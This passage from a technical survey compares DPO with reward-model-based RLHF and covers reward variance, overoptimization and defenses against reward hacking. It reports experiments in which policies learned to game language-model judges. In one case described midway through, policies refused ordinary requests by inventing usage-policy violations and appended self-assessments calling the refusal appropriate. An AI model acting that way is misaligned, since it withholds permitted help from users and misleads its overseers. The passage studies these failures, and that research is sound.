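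This form need not restrict which preferences DPO can express. Rafailov and colleagues count two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. In the example, subtracting 1.03 from the rewards 0, 1 and 2 gives the equivalent rewards −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the log-ratios in the table above. Under mild assumptions, every reward function has one equivalent in DPO's form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1.

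Zeng and colleagues note that the argument allows the policy to be any probability distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, and much of the theory comparing DPO with two-stage training concerns the effects of this limit. Even with a flexible network, the two kinds of reward model may learn different things from a limited set of pairs, despite being equivalent in principle.

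### How well the implicit reward ranks new answers

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. They then differ only in how they score an answer. The explicit model reads the whole answer and takes a weighted sum of the numbers in its hidden representation. The DPO policy's score, called the implicit reward, adds up a log-ratio for every token.

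Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both on one preference dataset, using models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 percent of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

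Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and separated changes of wording from changes of subject:

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
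| | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math (RewardMATH) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Math answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was inaccurate on new wording, but a change of subject did not reduce its accuracy more than the explicit model's. After training on chat data, the implicit reward scored ten points higher than the explicit model on math and code. After training on math, it was barely better than chance on math answers from another source, while the explicit model was almost perfect.

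The explanation Razin and colleagues offer is that the implicit reward depends too much on particular tokens. Their analysis assumes that training leaves the hidden representations fixed. One step on a pair then changes the explicit score of a new answer in proportion to:

h_new · (h_w − h_l)

Here h is the hidden representation of each answer. These representations capture much of a text's meaning, so raising the winner's reward also raises the reward of a paraphrase. The implicit reward, however, depends on next-token probabilities, which must sum to one. Raising the probability that an answer begins with "Yes" lowers the probability that it begins with "Sure", so a paraphrase of the winner can lose reward.

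In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four agreeing answers served as winners and four disagreeing ones as losers, and both kinds of reward model learned to rank them perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit model remained perfect, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2 percent of pairs correctly, much worse than guessing. Training had made the implicit reward higher for disagreeing answers when the wording was new. Eight fixed answers are an extreme case, and accuracy fell much less on real data.

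Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a rival explanation, that the policy has the harder task because it must learn to do both. To separate correct from incorrect answers by a reward margin of δ, the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ and β both equal to 1, the factor is 2.7, so a policy that almost never wrote a correct answer could still almost never write one. The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward was 99.3 percent accurate on test pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model, but the policy did not produce a single correct cycle.

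On held-out pairs from the training dataset, Lin and colleagues found no gap, but Razin and colleagues found a ten-point gap on chat. Training details may explain some of this difference, as Lin and colleagues tuned the two kinds of model separately and trained DPO for a second pass through the data. The results on other datasets are easier to reconcile because the 2024 tests mainly involved shifts between chat, web answers and summaries, where new wording probably mattered more than in a shift from chat to math.

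Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared the two kinds of reward model on freshly sampled answers instead of stored pairs. They relabeled a dialogue dataset with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained both kinds on those labels, starting from the same small Pythia models. For each test prompt, they sampled between 2 and 16 answers and had each reward model pick the best and the worst. The explicit model picked more accurately at every sample size, and its estimates on validation pairs were closer to the true preference probabilities. The setup somewhat favors the explicit model because the gold labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

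Zhang and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward is too flexible. In Pythia-1.4B, the explicit reward model's output layer has about 2,000 weights, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the DPO policy memorized them almost perfectly over three passes, and its loss on correctly labeled pairs rose. The explicit model's training loss stayed at chance level. It might have memorized some of the labels in a longer run, but the DPO policy fit noise much faster with the same amount of training.

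None of these comparisons used a model larger than 8 billion parameters. Up to that size, the evidence favors an explicit reward model for judging reworded or freshly sampled answers, but is mixed on unfamiliar subjects.

### Which answers the pairs cover

DPO in its basic form never samples from the policy, so it learns people's preferences only from the answers in the dataset. In the three-answer example, one comparison allowed the second answer's probability to rise to 0.80. Adding enough comparisons between the second answer and either of the others would determine all the reward differences, and therefore the whole policy. Real prompts have far too many possible answers for a dataset to cover them all. The policy's behavior on the missing answers depends on how its weights generalize, and the loss has no term that penalizes mistakes there.

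Pairs are most useful when they contain the kind of answers the policy is likely to write. Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend sampling both answers from the reference model. For pairs that come from another model, they first fine-tune on the preferred answers and use the resulting model as the reference, which brings it closer to the data.

The choice of pairs to label also matters. Eight sampled answers to a prompt form 28 pairs, and sampling answers is cheap compared with paying people to judge them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) studies how to choose pairs from such a pool on a fixed labeling budget, before any labels exist.

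The value of a preference label depends on how much it reveals about the reward gap between two answers and on how much that gap affects what the final policy writes. These two factors can favor different pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label's information about the gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better answer wins. That is 0.25 for a tie, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and only 0.02 for a gap of 4, so labeling obvious comparisons adds little information. Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far a DPO policy falls short of the best one, and both depend on the selected pairs through a single matrix that combines the two factors. In tests on movie reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, choosing pairs to improve that matrix made better use of labels than common selection rules.

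The theory assumes that the policy's weights can represent the best policy. The method also selects only among answers sampled from the reference model, so it can't supply labels for answers that the trained policy might write but the reference model hardly ever does.

### Online DPO

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but gets its pairs from the current policy. The policy writes two or more answers to each prompt, a labeler picks a winner and a loser, the program takes DPO steps on the new pairs, and the cycle repeats. Some versions generate new answers for every batch. Others, usually called iterative DPO, generate a large set of pairs and train on all of them before starting another round. Either way, if the policy drifts toward bad answers, those answers appear in the next pairs, where the labeler can reject them.

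People could label the new pairs, but training would have to wait for them each time, so developers usually use a model instead. This can be a language model acting as a judge or an explicit reward model trained on the original human pairs. The policy can also label its own answers with its implicit reward, which requires no additional model.

Two experiments compared explicit and implicit labelers. Lin and colleagues measured a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which wrote eight answers per prompt. The answers the labeler judged best and worst formed the new pair. The gold model then compared the final policy with both its starting point and the preferred answers in the dataset, and the table gives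 the average of the two win rates.

| | Ordinary DPO | More rounds, implicit labeler | More rounds, explicit labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, two rounds | 10.1% | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three rounds | 63.3% | 66.8% | 72.7% |

Fresh pairs helped even when the policy labeled them itself, but they helped much more when the explicit reward model labeled them. This is probably because the explicit model extracts more information from the original pairs than DPO does, and online training passes the benefit on to the policy. The explicit model learned only from those pairs, and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, processing data cannot create new information.

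If so, some of the gain should be possible without new answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training an explicit model on the original pairs and using it to estimate the probability that each winner was really better. They then mixed these estimates with the hard labels in the DPO loss. The win rate rose from 63.3 to 68.0 percent, about half the improvement from iterative DPO.

A poor labeler can make online DPO worse than no training at all. In one test, 45 percent of the original labels were flipped, which left almost nothing to learn. Ordinary DPO still beat the starting model 52 percent of the time, but iterative DPO with an explicit labeler beat it only 24 percent of the time after one round and 17 percent after three. When 30 percent of the labels were flipped, iterative DPO still did better than ordinary DPO.

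Training with an external labeler changes only the policy's weights, but the developer still needs access to other models' outputs. Ordinary DPO needs the policy and the reference model's stored probabilities. Online DPO usually also needs a judge or reward model, which someone has to train or rent. When the labeler is a fixed reward model, the procedure differs from two-stage training mainly in the policy update, which uses which response scored higher but ignores by how much.

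## Training the policy against a fixed reward model

In two-stage training, the policy learns from a frozen reward model, and the size of each score affects the update.

### One training step

The training program draws a batch of prompts, the policy writes one or more answers to each, and the reward model scores them. The program then subtracts a KL penalty and a baseline b(x), which estimates how well the current policy does on that prompt on average. The result is the answer's advantage:

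A(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − b(x)

The middle term is the KL penalty for a single answer. Finally, the program moves the policy's weights in this direction:

average of A(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that in the three-answer example the untrained policy writes four answers, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. The penalty is zero because the policy still equals the reference model. The mean reward is 0.75, so the advantages are −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25.

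Without the baseline, no answer in this batch would have a negative advantage. If the reward model added 10 to every score without changing its preferences, the update would push up the probability of all four answers, including the bad ones. The effect of this added constant averages out over many batches because probabilities must sum to one, as *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) shows in a short derivation. The baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged and makes each update less noisy.

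With β = 1, training should settle at the best policy for this example. Under that policy, the reward minus the penalty is 1.03 for every answer, so all the advantages are zero.

The two most common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and instead samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline, as in the example above. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.83, which turns the advantages into −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division. Many GRPO implementations also move the KL penalty out of the advantage and into a separate term of the loss.

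Both algorithms can make several updates on one batch of answers, but the answers gradually become outdated as the policy changes. To limit this problem, the algorithms clip the update. Once a token's probability has moved beyond a set range in the favored direction, for example above 1.2 times its old value, moving it further no longer improves the loss.

### Labels for answers that nobody has read

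The reward model supplies all the scores in this stage, so developers can use prompts for which no person has compared answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judges learned from about 164,000 labeled examples, and the policies then trained on about 117,000 other prompts. Even a small run of 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 answers to each prompt, requires 25,600 scores.

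These scores only extrapolate from the original labels to answers that may look quite different from the labeled ones, so the policy's quality depends on how well the reward model generalizes.

### Why accuracy is not enough

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues trace this to the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the current policy's own answers to a prompt:

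Var(r) = average of (r(x, y) − mean score)², over answers y drawn from π(·|x)

The reward variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. In the three-answer example, this variance is 0.61 under the reference model. If the rewards were 0, 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the ranking would be just as accurate, but the variance would be 10,000 times smaller and every advantage 100 times smaller.

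Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix that case. It helps less when a reward model distinguishes between answers that the policy almost never writes but gives nearly equal scores to the ones it usually writes. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that when the reward model gives similar scores to the policy's responses to the same prompt, training is slow. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's score. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the gradient can't recover quickly because the higher derivatives are small too.

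In the main experiment, the policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a reward model called ArmoRM supplied the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these six reward models and the true reward.

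| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models beat training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few scorers, and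 including the deliberately compressed one helps explain the negative correlation with accuracy.

High variance speeds up training, but this advantage may not last. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner in long runs and may fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

Because reward variance depends on the policy's answers, no single reward model is best for every policy. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, and the best reward model varied by policy. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

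A later analysis, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), proves that some reward errors are harmless or even speed up policy training, while others slow it down without changing which policies rank highest. It proposes versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. Testing a reward model on the policy it will train is therefore more informative than checking its position on a general leaderboard.

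### How overoptimization develops

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022 with GPT-3 models and a gold reward model. They expressed the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- Best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger a means faster improvement at first, and a larger b means an earlier decline. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). The table uses invented coefficients, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

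| KL divergence | d | Gain, best-of-N | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 (N about 6) | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (N about 150) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 (N about 22,000) | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 |
| 144 | 12 | out of reach | 1.24 |
| 403 | 20 | out of reach | 0 |

In this example, a developer gets the largest gain by stopping reinforcement learning at a KL divergence of 55 and loses all of that gain by continuing to 403.

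The invented numbers follow the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, but it reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

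Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped considerably, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline by itself. If the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, selecting for high scores favors high noise as much as high true reward. The true reward still rises, but half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that are unlike those in the reward model's training data and don't follow the patterns it learned.

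Errors lead to this curve only if they favor the answers that optimization makes more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every true reward, for example, does no harm.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

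√(min(log M, K))

Letting K grow much faster than log M therefore brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. More data also has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 25 percent. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score for the smallest reward model. A log M curve fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better supported than the exact square-root form. The experiments used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

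### Recent evidence from open-ended tasks

The same rise and fall appears with newer models and language-model judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science questions. A fixed judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of written criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

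For the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by 21.5 percentage points at step 600. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

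Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller Qwen3 models, fine-tuned on its scores, as the training judges. When the training judges scored without reasoning first, training scores rose while gold scores fell, which is a familiar pattern. Judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies with very high gold scores, but those scores alone don't show that the problem was solved.

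The answers were bad. The policies had learned to refuse requests by claiming that they broke a usage policy, to invent a policy that fit the request, and to add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, also overrated these answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gap between the training score and the gold score is useful evidence of overoptimization, but the absence of a gap doesn't rule it out, because both judges can overrate the same bad answers.

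### Why more labels may not help

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that a fixed reward model may be unsafe even with unlimited preference data if it is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights reproduces human judgment exactly.

A misspecified reward model can't be accurate on every answer, so training finds the parameters that work best on the answers in the data. Those answers usually come from the starting policy. As the policy changes, it produces different answers, for which other parameters would work better.

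Suppose the true reward, as judged by people, is 1, 2, 2 and 1 for answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its length by a fixed number. If the starting policy almost always writes 100 or 200 words, a reward model trained on unlimited labels of its answers will raise the score by about 1 per 100 words, which is right for those lengths. The policy then learns to write longer answers. From 300 to 400 words the true reward falls by 1, but the frozen reward model's score still rises by about 1. More labels on the starting policy's answers wouldn't fix this, because they would produce the same slope.

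Let θ₁ be the reward-model weights with the lowest expected loss on the starting policy's answers, and θ₂ the weights with the lowest expected loss on a later policy's answers. On the later policy's answers, θ₁ usually has a higher loss than θ₂ and, by definition, never a lower one. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the fitted weights approach θ₁ rather than θ₂, which makes them a statistically inconsistent estimate of θ₂. The policy updates then use the wrong advantages, so training may never reach the best policy, however long it runs.

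Without misspecification, the problem would disappear with unlimited samples from the starting policy, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability and the samples would eventually reveal the true reward differences everywhere. The argument also doesn't establish how large the error is. A flexible reward model may need only small compromises, and a policy that changes little may never reach the answers where those compromises matter. As a remedy, Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model between rounds of policy training.

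### Defenses that leave the reward model unchanged

The KL penalty is the standard defense, but the evidence that it does more than slow training is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on training settings. Liu and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty and left it out.

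Stopping early requires knowing when true quality peaks, which the reward model's scores can't show. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts.

Another defense is to train several reward models and lower an answer's reward when they disagree. This fails when all of them share the same mistake, such as favoring longer answers.

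Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of the advantage instead. If a bad answer wrongly gets a positive advantage, the update makes it more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily a small error in the reward model could have caused this. Since the score is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in the answer's hidden representation h, the smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage A is:

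Δ = |A| / ‖h − h_mean‖

h_mean is the average representation of the answers in the group. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers, both at a distance of 2 from the average, have advantages of 0.6 and 0.1. The first has a Δ of 0.3 and keeps two-thirds of its advantage. The second has a Δ of 0.05, so its factor is −1 and the update pushes its probability down instead of up.

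Ono and colleagues compared the defenses on summarization (TL;DR) and chat (AlpacaFarm). The table shows win rates, as judged by a gold model, against human-written reference answers for summarization and the datasets' reference answers for chat. Plain training used Dr. GRPO.

| Task and policy | Before training | Plain training | Three-model ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
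| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, plain training left both policies worse than before. The ensemble helped there but hurt on summarization, perhaps partly because its members were made smaller to keep the total size comparable. SignCert-PO beat plain training in five of the six tests. In the remaining test, another defense that Ono and colleagues tested did best, at 78.3 percent.

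During plain training of the smallest policy, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell toward 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. With SignCert-PO, it stayed around 60 percent. SignCert-PO's final gold score was higher than the best that plain training ever reached, so even perfect early stopping would not have matched it. The gold score still collapsed when the KL penalty was very small. The researchers chose the settings for every method by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

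Other defenses change what the policy can exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the score. They report better results than with a KL penalty, but their theory doesn't rule out the policy settling in a broad region where the reward model is wrong. Yang and colleagues randomly ignore 30 to 50 percent of the written criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. Ignoring about half of the criteria reduced the fall in the stronger judge's score from 21.5 to 16.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions.

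### A fixed judge that stayed accurate

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) describe a fixed judge that remained reliable while the policy changed in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. The judge, a model with about 26 billion parameters, estimates the probability that a math solution's final answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 labeled solutions from other models and then froze it. With this calibration, about 80 percent of the solutions it scores at 0.8 should be correct.

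With a fixed, calibrated judge supplying the reward, 100 steps of GRPO training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Accuracy reached 76.9 percent when the reward came from the answer key and 72.8 percent with random rewards. Over the 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same base model's ordinary next-token probabilities. The calibrated judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign of reward hacking.

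This shows that a frozen scorer doesn't necessarily become unreliable as soon as the policy changes. But a math answer is right or wrong whatever its style, and a judge many times larger than the policy can often tell which. Open-ended preferences have no fixed answer, and a policy can raise its score through length, tone or a confident self-assessment. The run was also short. Yang and colleagues' policies were still improving at step 100 and peaked only around steps 200 to 240, although steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable.

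The calibration weakened even within tasks that have checkable answers. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being right, but only 17 percent were correct. On code, only 74 percent of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled examples from the new kind of task. For math, an answer key can supply those labels, but for open-ended preferences, people would have to judge the current policy's answers.

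## When a separate reward model should help, in theory

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which methods with a separate reward model outperformed direct training on preference pairs, and they set out to explain why. The result is puzzling because a policy trained on a reward model's scores learns about human preferences only indirectly. Some information may be lost when the reward model is fitted, and by the data processing inequality, none can be added. Sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any either, if their labels come from a reward model fitted to the original pairs. By this reasoning, direct training should do at least as well as two-stage training, and it is simpler.

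### When the two methods must agree

Swamy and colleagues first prove that, under idealized conditions, training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it produces the same policy as training the policy directly on the preference data. A policy, like a reward model, gives every answer a score, which is its log-probability. The theorem assumes that the two kinds of model can express the same set of scoring functions and that training always finds the exact optimum. Its simplest version replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness and has no reference model, which is equivalent to using a uniform distribution as the reference.

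The proof has two steps. Both methods minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs, so if they search the same set of scoring functions, they find the same one, r. Direct training stops there, with a policy π_direct whose log-probabilities equal r. Two-stage training goes on to compute the best policy for r, which, with β = 1, is:

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x) = exp(log π_direct(y|x)) / Z(x) = π_direct(y|x)

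Z(x) equals 1 because the probabilities of π_direct add up to 1. The second stage therefore returns the same policy that direct training found.

The same argument shows that two-stage training and DPO agree when there is a reference model. That version also assumes that the policy class contains the policies that would minimize the loss if any distribution were allowed. Neither version requires the pairs to be numerous or varied, so if the data are sparse or unrepresentative, both methods make the same mistakes.

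### A gap the theorem does not predict

Swamy and colleagues then tested the theorem, keeping the methods as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarize forum posts, using about 92,900 preference pairs. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. It differed only in its last layer, which produced a score instead of token probabilities.

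For the two-stage method, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the fixed reward model scored them, and the policy trained on the best and worst with the DPO loss. This is online DPO with a single large batch of fresh answers. Differences between DPO and PPO can't explain the results, because both methods used the DPO loss. Reward variance can't explain them either, because the policy update didn't use the size of the scores.

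A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, gives the win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three training runs per method:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
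| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

DPO and online DPO from the supervised model took the same number of training steps, but online DPO was about six points ahead at both sizes. A second round of training doesn't explain the gap either, because online DPO on top of DPO beat two passes of DPO by seven points. Neither comparison used new human labels. With 600 test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the six-point gaps are probably real, while the difference between the last two rows for the larger model means little. Online DPO also scored better on the training objective, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely found a weakness in GPT-4o.

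Swamy and colleagues examined five explanations for the gap and judged each of them insufficient.

The simplest argument for a separate reward model is that feedback on the policy's current answers is more useful than feedback on old ones. One objection is that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old preference pairs, and that anyone who has the reward model could in principle compute the best policy without sampling. But this objection is only about what information is available, and sampling may still be the most practical way to get that information into the policy.

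The gap might also arise because DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model on answers outside the dataset. But in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap, and SimPO does well with no reference model. Both methods also used the same form of regularization in these experiments.

Online training might also do better because it poses an easier optimization problem. Redundant examples can save computation, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier even when the solution is already determined. If this were the cause, more redundant examples should help more. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of training examples by adding new prompts, the win rate barely changed.

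Reward models may make better use of varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset in which the supervised model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO starting from the DPO policy still improved on it, but online DPO starting from the supervised model only matched ordinary DPO. The researchers had expected the second result, because the reward model was then relabeling the same kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labeled. It shows that where the pairs come from affects the size of online DPO's advantage.

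Finally, explicit reward models may generalize better to unfamiliar answers. They did in these experiments, but they were also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset. Better generalization doesn't explain this difference on familiar text, which appeared even though the two models had the same starting point and the same data.

### Judging can be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on the generation–verification gap, the observation that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. In their example of a maze, it is easier to check that a route reaches the goal without passing through a wall than to know the right direction at every point.

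If the rule behind people's preferences is fairly simple, a neural network may learn it from relatively few comparisons, even if the network is large enough to represent much more complicated rules. Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of research suggesting that large networks tend toward simple functions. The second stage then looks for the best policy for the simple reward learned in the first, so two-stage training in effect searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labeled pairs but are not optimal for any simple reward, and it needs more comparisons to rule those out.

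They prove that if the policy class can represent the best policy for every simple reward, two-stage training gives the same result as direct training restricted to policies that are each best for some simple reward. They know of no way to impose that restriction on direct training except by fitting a simple reward model first.

This is consistent with the equivalence theorem. Every reward function has a matching policy, but computing one from the other can be hard. A reward model scores only the finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists, so its probabilities must reflect how good the possible continuations are. The value of those continuations is the ideal prefix score from reward-guided decoding, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a soft Q-function.

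A simple reward can have a very complicated soft Q-function, because the Q-function depends on everything the reference model might write next. DPO has to learn the Q-function from the preference pairs. Two-stage training learns only the simple reward from the pairs and leaves the Q-function to the second stage, which requires compute but no labels.

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues complicates this account, because their DPO policy learned to recognize correct cycles without learning to write any. The result still fits the idea of a restricted search. DPO training changes a policy little once it ranks the training pairs correctly, even if it writes poor answers, whereas the second stage of two-stage training keeps updating the policy until its own answers score well.

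Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for best-of-N selection with a small and a large policy. The size of the reward model made almost no difference to win rates, while the larger policy clearly raised them. But they tested N only up to 25, and Gao and colleagues, who optimized much harder, found that larger reward models did hold up better.

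### Experiments that remove the gap

If this explanation is right, a separate reward model should stop helping when judging a response is as complicated as writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

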